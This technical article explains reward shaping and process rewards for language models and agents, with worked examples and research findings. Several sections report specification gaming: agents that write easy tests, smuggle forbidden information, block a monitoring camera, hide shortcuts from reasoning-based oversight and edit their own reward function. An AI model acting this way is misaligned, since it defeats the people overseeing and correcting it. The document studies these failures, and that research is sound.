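
Suppose the prover succeeds half the time from the current partial solution, α is 1, and the model can choose between two steps:

| | Step X | Step Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success afterwards | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Prover's chance of success afterwards | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Step's own progress reward | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Score with only the step's own progress | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Score with later progress included | 1.3 | 1.1 |

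The model would do better with X, but the method ranks Y higher because the prover does better with Y. Including later progress correctly ranks X above Y, because a model that succeeds 90% of the time after X will gain another 0.5 on average before it answers.

The departure also gives the progress reward its influence. In a method without a critic, such as REINFORCE, including all later progress would only multiply the average update by 1 + α, though it could make the updates less noisy. The same happens if the model acts as its own prover, because A^π ranks the actions in a state exactly as Q^π does. Setlur and colleagues therefore used a different policy as the prover and found that even a prover weaker than the model could help. Reinforcement learning with their rewards was five to six times as sample-efficient as training on outcomes and more than 6% more accurate.

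### Steps that a proof checker can verify

DeepSeek's second objection, that correct steps are hard to recognise, mostly does not apply to formal mathematics. The program Lean checks proofs written in its own language, which consist of commands called tactics, and reports which tactics fail. Kim and Yun used these reports as process rewards. They treated the proof so far as the state and a tactic as the action, and used no critic.

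Every tactic in a proof that Lean accepts scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the failed tactic and all later ones score −0.1. The method subtracts from each score the average outcome of four attempts at the same theorem. It applies the result to the tactic's first token, which names the kind of step, in addition to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole proof.

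If one attempt in four succeeds, its tactics each get 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In the failed attempts, sound tactics get −0.30 and the rest get −0.35, so the method discourages a sound step nearly as much as an error. The tactic scores matter most when all four attempts fail, because GRPO alone then provides no learning signal, while the tactic scores still favour sound steps slightly over errors.

The researchers trained STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 examples. The table shows the share of theorems for which at least one of 64 attempts succeeded. MiniF2F contains olympiad-level problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

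| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic rewards only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Adding tactic rewards to the outcome reward raised the score on MiniF2F by 1.3 points, or about three problems, but did not raise it on ProofNet. With 32 attempts, the gains were 1.4 points on MiniF2F and 1.2 on ProofNet. A second model gained 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet with 64 attempts. For STP-Lean, tactic rewards alone did worse than the outcome reward alone with 64 attempts, but with 32 attempts they did better on ProofNet (18.3% against 17.4%). Crediting each tactic with the sum of later scores made training unstable.

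Kim and Yun show that the tactic scores in any one proof can be written as differences in a potential, which is true of any list of numbers. They present the potential only as a way of understanding the design and do not claim policy invariance. The invariance theorem needs one potential for each state, whereas the same opening tactic here earns 1 if the proof later succeeds and −0.05 if it later fails.

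Lean's checks also don't measure whether a valid step is useful. In one failed attempt at a 2019 olympiad problem about a function on the integers, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the given equation, simplified the results and called a tactic that couldn't handle the remaining goal. Only that tactic got the heavier penalty. The substitutions were valid but didn't advance the proof, so a reward for progress would have given them little or nothing.

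### Subgoals for web agents

No program can check each step of a task on the web, so developers use another language model. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide each task into subgoals, such as opening the right page and then finding an item on it. They trained a network called the potential critic to estimate progress from 0 to 1. For a successful run that reached the first two of its three subgoals at steps 2 and 4 and ended at step 9, the training labels were about 0.17 at step 1, 0.5 at step 3 and 0.87 at step 7.

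A separate critic, trained only on outcomes, estimates P(s), the chance of completing the whole task from state s. The shaping reward for moving from s to s' is α[P(s') − P(s)].

The researchers trained Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and tested it on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on realistic websites:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before training | 6.4% |
| After imitating demonstrations | 30.9% |
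| Reinforcement learning without the potential critic | about 35% |
| Reinforcement learning with the potential critic | 43.0% |

Most of the rise from 6.4% came from the demonstrations. The subgoal rewards account for about 8 points, still twice what reinforcement learning added without them.

They also changed how the agent failed. It got stuck midway in about 21% of its runs, compared with 33% after imitation alone, but wrong endings rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues see this as progress, because the agent now reaches the end of the task and fails on the answer. They also note that the language model judging success often checks for the right final page and overlooks details of the answer. The outcome reward in this study was therefore open to error.

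The paper gives up the strict guarantee of policy invariance in its background section, in favour of a reward that is easier to learn from, but later claims that the subgoals don't bias the agent away from the true task. The formula doesn't support that claim, because it leaves out the discount and the potential at the end of a successful run is close to 1 when it should be 0.

Suppose there is no discounting, α is 0.3, and two routes start from an estimated progress of 0. The first succeeds 60% of the time and ends with a progress of 0.5 because it skips some subgoals. The second succeeds 50% of the time and always ends with a progress of 1. The first is worth 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the second 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8, so the agent would prefer the second even though it succeeds less often. Successful routes that skip subgoals may well exist, since about 40% of the successful runs in the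 researchers' check had not completed every subgoal.

### How far ahead the credit reaches

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) introduces a task small enough that the best policy can be computed exactly. The agent has to identify a hidden target by consulting tools that give unreliable evidence. It incurs a penalty for using them and decides when to stop and answer.

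Suppose the agent believes with 80% confidence that the answer is A rather than B, and a tool is right 70% of the time. One result can't change the agent's answer, because even if the tool points to B, A is still more likely at 63%. Two results for B would lower the probability of A to 42%, so the agent would switch to B. Consulting the tool twice raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 82.6%, while consulting it once doesn't raise it at all. A process reward for immediate improvement trains the agent to answer straight away. An agent that looks ahead makes the first call if the gain in accuracy from two calls is worth making them.

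Wu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and compared their choices with those of several known strategies. Models trained on the outcome came closest to the best policy, while those trained on one-step process rewards came closest to a strategy that values each tool call as if the agent had to answer immediately afterwards. The same difference appeared in a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters, even when the researchers reworded the tool descriptions.

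They then varied how much credit an action received for later progress, using a discount from 0, which counted only immediate progress, to 1, which counted all later progress in full. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the models switched from the short-sighted strategy to the best one. Above roughly 0.9 to 0.95, the process reward no longer favoured a wrong action in any of the test situations.

A third set of models received potential-based process rewards and stayed close to the best policy. For these rewards the paper does claim policy invariance, and it proves this for potentials that depend on the whole interaction history, under the usual conditions on the discount and the final potential. The evidence comes from small tasks with hand-written scorers and does not include a test of potential-based rewards on the pretrained language model.

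### Claims of invariance that do not hold

Several other recent papers invoke the invariance theorem for language models, and some of them overlook the condition on the final potential. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trains a network to add a bonus to the usual reward for a response. The bonus is approximately a sum of changes in a potential φ, which without discounting comes to

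φ(prompt and response) − φ(prompt)

Chu argues in a proof sketch that the total bonus doesn't depend on the policy because it depends only on the first and last states. But the last state contains the finished response, which the policy generated. Any score for a finished response can be written in this form, so the argument would imply that every possible bonus is safe. Chu reports a win rate of 90.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, compared with 84.3% for GRPO without the bonus. The bonus may well improve the model, but there is no guarantee that the original reward still determines which responses are best.

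*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar claim for a bonus that rewards good reasoning when the final answer is correct. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 − α + αq, where q is the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 1. With α at 0.3, a policy that is right 90% of the time with a quality of 0.2 earns 0.68 on average, while one that is right 80% of the time with a quality of 0.9 earns 0.78. The less accurate policy earns more, so the bonus has changed the optimum. The proposed potential depends on whether the answer will be correct, which the text written so far does not determine.

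A sounder approach is to have a language model write the potential, since the theorem then guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a progress function for each subtask. It claims this invariance and also claims that the potential gives the value function a better starting point, but the second claim holds only if the progress function is reasonably accurate. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that Eureka and Text2Reward, two well-known systems in which language models write rewards, use general dense rewards that the theorem doesn't cover. It recommends that such systems either use potentials or explain why they need something else.

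### An overseer's judgement in place of a critic

In all these methods, the model can still learn from what happens later in the task. This is usually the point of reinforcement learning, but it also lets the model discover plans in which an innocent-looking step sets up an exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to prevent this in *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval).

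Ordinary training judges a step by r + γV(s'), where V reflects the rewards that later steps actually earned. MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's approval:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The overseer, a person or another model, rates how promising the step looks for the task as a whole. The step receives no credit for later rewards, so the optimisation is myopic, but the approval is non-myopic because the overseer looks ahead. If the approval equalled γV*(s'), the discounted optimal value of the next state, the model would choose the same actions as under ideal ordinary training.

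The researchers tested MONA in three environments:

- In a programming task, a model wrote tests and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the first step's reward came from a judgement of the tests, so the model gained nothing by making them easy.
- In a loan task, a model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision, for which the reward was biased by nationality. Ordinary training led the model to smuggle the information into the summary, and MONA did not.
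- In a grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

MONA agents earned less of the measured reward than ordinary agents, which exploited the flaws, but they did better on the tasks as intended. A more serious drawback appears when the overseer doesn't recognise a good long plan, because the model then can't learn it from its results. In the tool example, an overseer who saw no point in a first call would hold the agent at 80% when 82.6% was possible. The amount of performance MONA loses therefore depends on the overseer's foresight, and results from three small environments can't establish how large that loss would be on harder work.

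MONA also does nothing to stop a model from misleading the overseer within a single step. The overseer can rate only what it sees, which the model can learn to change.

### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

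Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement, because the model could avoid the penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by not mentioning it. For example, a shortcut might earn 0.5 in task reward, with a penalty of 1 for mentioning it. The model would then get −0.5 for a shortcut it mentions, 0 for an honest attempt that fails and 0.5 for a shortcut it doesn't mention, so the penalty makes hiding the shortcut the best choice.

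Potential-based shaping would not have solved the problem, because the task reward would still have favoured shortcuts. A penalty that cancelled out by the end of the answer would have given the model no lasting incentive to hide its shortcuts or to give them up. Removing the incentive to take shortcuts requires a better check on the result.

Lean's step rewards are less exposed to this problem because each tactic is part of the proof, so a model can't hide a faulty tactic and still have a proof to submit. Written reasoning can change while the answer stays the same, so a reward on it can affect only how the model describes its work. Google's figures come from one accidental run, not a controlled experiment, but the company cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers read that reasoning to check for cheating, which is harder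 to catch when a model has learned to leave out its shortcuts.

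## Designer-written or learned values: the arguments

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the rule that a reward should specify what an agent should achieve, not how. Google's accidental penalty broke this rule. Other researchers think designers should more closely guide how an agent reaches its goal, because it may otherwise succeed in ways nobody wanted.

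### Rewarding only the result

Sutton and Barto assume that an agent learns to maximise whatever earns it reward, including things the designer meant only as hints. Suppose that in their chess example a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and each capture 0.2. A loss after twelve captures then earns 1.4, more than the 1.2 for a win after one capture.

Designers rarely follow the rule. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for an agent in a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, and could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Every available algorithm could learn from a reward based only on whether the agent was hungry, yet 97% of the participants shaped the reward.

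Participants had to choose only four numbers for the reward function, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, but 53% submitted a function that failed to encode the task. One participant gave the agent 0.3 for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. The best policy was then to stand at the water and drink, which earned up to 60 per episode without eating. To choose their numbers, 83% of participants ranked how good each state seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

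Shaping still lets many algorithms learn faster in this grid, but the benefit depends heavily on the rest of the setup. Over 5,000 training episodes, the same reward function produced about 232,000 steps without hunger with one algorithm and 107 with another. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did with them, and the ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 had almost no correlation with the ranking at 0.8. The plain task reward was the best reward for two of the four algorithms they tested.

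Booth and colleagues also note that Sutton and Barto break their own rule. One agent in their textbook, Dyna-Q+, receives a bonus that grows with the time since it last tried an action.

The main objection to rewarding only results is that the reward gives no information about most states, so the critic has to estimate their value by generalising. The CoinRun agent, for example, had a correct reward and still learned to run to the wall. A denser reward would not have helped, because the coin was always beside the wall in training, and a bonus for approaching the coin would have matched a bonus for approaching the wall at every step. The designer needs levels where the coin is somewhere else, and in those levels the sparse reward already favours the coin.

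Sutton and Barto would instead put the designer's advice in the initial policy or initial value function. For an agent that stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping amounts to setting the initial value function, so it fits their recommendation even though it changes the reward. The chess designer could turn the 0.2 per captured piece into a potential that returns to 0 when the game ends. With no discounting, the quick win would then be worth 1 and the loss −1, and the program would still learn early on that captures tend to help.

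### The argument from guidance

Some writers on AI safety forums argue that designers should guide agents more closely, because a sparse, distant reward leaves open how the agent will earn it. They imagine a simulated two-legged robot that gets a reward only for climbing a mountain 15 kilometres away. If training succeeds at all, the robot might exploit an error in the physics simulation to fling itself across the map instead of walking. Rewarding each foot placement would leave far fewer possibilities, so the designer could better predict the result.

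For example, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid that can move only between neighbouring squares has 70 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one. A reward at the goal makes all 70 equally good. If the designer adds a small penalty for every square off one chosen route, only that route is optimal.

Potential-based shaping can't do this because it preserves the whole set of optimal policies. All 70 routes remain optimal under any potential, and if flinging itself across the map is the robot's fastest way to the summit, no potential will change that. A good potential can only make the robot likely to learn to walk before it discovers the error.

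The argument also depends on sparse rewards being able to train such an agent. Its supporters accept that sparse rewards usually can't do this alone, and that successful systems get guidance from elsewhere, such as pretraining or the rules of a game. Critics reply that an agent can have enough guidance to learn and still surprise its designers. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a model it has learned, mastered chess this way, and nobody could have worked out its strategies from its source code.

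A stronger objection is that the designer may understand the task less well than the agent eventually will. Each extra signal is another chance to make a mistake, and the experts in Booth and colleagues' study made mistakes with only four numbers. Learning the signals from data does not remove the problem. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learned reward guarantees a good policy if its average error is low enough. But it also shows that a reward with a low error on its training data can produce a very poor policy, mainly because the trained agent visits different states from those in the data.

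For example, a learned reward might be correct in 999 out of 1,000 equally common states and too high by 5 in the remaining one. Its average error is 0.005, but an agent that can stay in that one state collects the full error of 5 at every step.

The case for guidance is therefore strongest where the designer knows the method well and cares about it, as with a robot's gait. It is weaker where the designer can recognise success but doesn't know how best to achieve it.

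### Whether a reward states a goal

Both arguments treat the reward as a description of what the trained agent will pursue. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejects this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward shapes an agent's cognition by making some actions more likely in some situations, rather than specifying a goal.

Turner's example is an agent that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens the processes that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. Turner argues that even if the agent later works out that the button causes the reward, it would have no reason to seize the button, because training has strengthened its tendency to tidy up and never a tendency to seek reward.

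Turner thinks most practitioners wrongly read rewards as a measure of how good each state and action is. In a footnote, he calls reward shaping the most prominent exception. A designer who rewards a soccer robot for reaching the ball does so to build a habit, not because the designer values reaching the ball for its own sake.

Some participants ranked states by how good they seemed, which supports Turner's account of practitioners. Booth and colleagues conclude instead that designers should remember that the algorithm maximises total reward. The two views are compatible if the algorithm pushes the agent towards more reward but the agent it produces pursues a different goal.

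If Turner is right, a designer should ask which behaviour a shaping reward strengthens, and worry less about preserving the optimal policy. By this standard, potentials can be weak. In REINFORCE, one of the algorithms Turner's essay covers, a potential leaves the average update unchanged, so it strengthens the same actions as the task reward alone. A plain bonus for reaching the ball, however, builds the habit of going to it.

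Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that training favours whatever earns more reward. He argued that an agent that understands its situation and chooses actions for their expected reward will earn more reward than one that tries to complete the task, when the two goals call for different actions. He therefore expects training to select the reward-seeking agent over time.

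Lukas Finnveden suggested that whether an agent learns to pursue its reward or the task depends on how often the two differ. If they differ only when the agent seizes control of its reward, training may never include that case. But if people rate the agent's work, it can almost always earn slightly more reward by thinking about what will please them. Byrnes replied that other features of training, such as a preference for simpler solutions, could still favour an agent that pursues the task.

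Finnveden's reasoning also applies to plain shaping bonuses. They make reward differ from the task at many steps, so an agent that follows the reward often has an advantage over one that follows the task. Potential-based rewards give it no such advantage, because they add the same total over a complete episode whatever the agent does.

Turner later added a note limiting the essay to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which learn a policy without planning. AlphaZero is a common counterexample because it plans. When its search reaches the end of a game, it uses the actual result, and with enough search these results would replace the network's estimates entirely. When ahead, programs of this type will give up pieces or territory to make a narrow win safer, as expected if they pursue only the win. Turner responds that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from its learned estimates, because in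 a real game the search usually stops long before the end.

In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Seth Herd argues that highly capable agents trained by reinforcement learning will probably optimise for reward unless their developers take great care to prevent it. He notes that humans plan with a model of the world at least sometimes, which puts them outside the scope of Turner's essay.

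Turner returned to the question in *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He argues that hard-coding the answers to a test is an unintended solution, but does not show that a language model's goal is the reward signal itself. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards editing its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

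That result shows that tampering was rare in one experiment, but not why the model chose its other actions. Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test for this. He also considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it.

The choice of reward function matters a great deal, whether or not agents want reward. Byrnes points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that reversing the sign of AlphaZero's reward would train a program that is superhuman at losing.

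### Correcting an agent's values too little or too much

Byrnes presents the disagreement as a dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He considers a future AI system with a fixed reward function and a critic that keeps learning. The critic's values fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. If the reward depends on human approval, for example, the system may learn to force people to approve.

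The developers could stop the critic from learning before this happens, but the system's values would then depend on what it happened to learn first. Byrnes thinks a more serious problem is that those values may extend badly to new situations. A concept such as "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, and new technology can create cases in which only some of them fit. On this account, goal misgeneralisation comes from correcting values too little, and specification gaming comes from correcting them towards a flawed reward.

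Stopping at the right moment would solve the problem if the system learned the intended values first and the loopholes later. Byrnes doubts that it would learn them in that order. People can penalise only the lies they catch, so the rule "don't get caught" fits their penalties at least as well as "don't lie". He expects the system to learn "don't get caught" first, because other people's annoyance is direct evidence for it.

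He is more interested in stopping some corrections and allowing others. In his theory, people learn compassion from contact with others, and the brain pauses this learning when nobody is there, so they don't unlearn compassion just because they can get away with harming someone far away.

One reader questioned whether values would extend as badly as Byrnes fears, since language models such as Claude can already reason about fairly unusual moral cases, and people also learn much of their morality from culture. Byrnes anticipates part of this reply in the essay, arguing that strange scenarios are not truly new to a language model because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

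Byrnes offers no solution to the dilemma. MONA accepts one side of it by preventing later rewards from correcting earlier steps. This blocks some exploits but leaves the agent dependent on the overseer's foresight.

### Four ways to reward the same task

The designer can use the task reward alone, add a potential-based shaping reward, add a plain dense reward, or add a dense reward and later withdraw it. The table shows what determines the agent's values in each case. The designer also writes the task reward, so "task reward" in the table means the designer's statement of the goal.

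| Training | Starting values | Optimal behaviour | Behaviour in new situations | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | The agent's initial settings | Task reward | The agent's generalisation from what it has experienced | It never finds the reward, or values something that merely accompanied it |
| Outcome plus potential | The designer's potential, added to the initial settings | Task reward | The same, but the potential has influenced what it experienced | A poor potential slows or traps it |
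| Dense without a potential | The initial settings, which the dense reward soon changes | Task reward and dense reward together | Generalisation from both rewards | It collects the dense reward instead of doing the task well |
| Dense, then withdrawn | The same as above | Task reward, after the withdrawal | Generalisation that may include old habits | Bad habits remain, or useful ones fade |

None of the four gives the designer direct control over new situations, because the rewards in an agent's experience can be consistent with several sets of values. A potential over both states and actions is a partial exception, because the designer's ranking still has an effect in states the agent has never seen.

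Dense rewards can also fail in ways that a success rate doesn't show. Wang and colleagues, who had a language model write reward code, point out that a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes. Suppose finishing a task earns 1, each step earns 0.06 and the time limit is 30 steps. With no discounting, an agent that always finishes at step 10 earns 1.6 per episode, while one that always waits until step 30 earns 2.8, even though both have a 100% success rate.

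The effect of removing a shaping reward depends on the kind of reward. In the corridor with potentials, the fully trained agent's shaped estimates in s2 are 0.11 for a right step and −0.044 for a left step. When the designer removes the shaping, both estimates are 0.7 too low, but the right step still has the higher one, so the agent keeps walking to the goal while its estimates recover. If the designer instead removes a plain bonus that made turning back the best choice, the agent starts with the wrong preference and has to unlearn it.

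Designers can also add the dense reward late in training. *From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared four schedules in robot-arm and 3D navigation tasks: sparse throughout, dense throughout, dense then sparse, and sparse then dense. The dense rewards used a potential based on distance to the goal. Agents on the sparse-then-dense schedule had the highest success rates and needed the least experience.

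Park and colleagues compare this to maze experiments by the psychologist Edward Tolman. Rats that had first explored a maze without a reward did better than other rats once a reward was introduced. Early freedom may help an agent similarly, if it can learn something useful before it finds the goal.

The agent's results can also determine how much the designer's advice counts. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2020 method by Hu and others that learns how much weight to give the shaping reward to improve performance on the original task. This can reduce the effect of bad advice, but the method needs some task reward before it can distinguish good advice from bad.

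### When an agent stops learning early

In theory, potential-based shaping lets the designer influence how an agent learns but not which policies are optimal. Park and colleagues' results fit this claim. Their four schedules share the same optimal policies, so the differences between the trained agents must have come from how they learned.

The influence on the path can also be small. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) notes that methods such as PPO often evaluate an action using the rewards over several later steps, so the potentials of the states in between cancel. Over three steps from s1 to s4 in the corridor, the shaping rewards add up to 0.729 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.056, whatever potentials the designer gave s2 and s3. PPO usually combines short and long stretches of steps, so some of the guidance remains.

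The claim about the end of learning applies only if the agent finishes learning. For example, an agent might be in a hall with two doors, each leading to a room with an exit. The exit gives a reward of 0.6 in the room behind door A and 1 in the room behind door B. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, door A is worth 0.54 and door B is worth 0.9.

The agent is a tabular Q-learner with a learning rate α of 0.5 and estimates that start at 0. It takes the door with the higher estimate, but in one episode out of ten it picks a door at random. The designer wrongly believes that room A is more promising and sets the potentials to 0.5 for the hall, 0.8 for room A and 0.3 for room B.

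The first trip through door A then earns a shaping reward of 0.22, and the first trip through door B earns −0.23. The agent needs three trips through door B to discover that B is better. While it prefers A, it takes B in only one episode in twenty.

| Potentials | Runs that prefer B after 20 episodes | Runs that prefer B after very long training |
|---|---|---|
| None | About half | All |
| Room B higher (the two values swapped) | Nearly all | All |
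| Room A higher | About 16% | All |

The theorem holds for all three agents and correctly predicts the last column. After 20 episodes, however, the designer's mistake determines the outcome in most runs. If an agent stops learning at that point, its effective values come more from the potential than from the task reward.

If training stops early and there is no shaping, the agent's choice depends largely on chance. The agent usually settles on whichever door it happens to try twice first, a small example of the dependence on early learning that Byrnes describes. For an agent that won't finish learning, a shaping potential mostly replaces chance with the designer's guess, which is an improvement if that guess is better than random.

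The designer's guess may be better than the task reward. Suppose the reward of 1 behind door B is a programming error and the designer wants the agent to use door A. Stopping training after 20 episodes then gives the intended behaviour in about 84% of runs, and further training removes it in every run. A potential can counteract a flawed task reward only while learning is incomplete.

Learning also finishes sooner in places the agent visits often. If an agent has walked its usual route thousands of times and entered a side room only twice, the designer's guess no longer affects its values along the route but still affects them in the side room.
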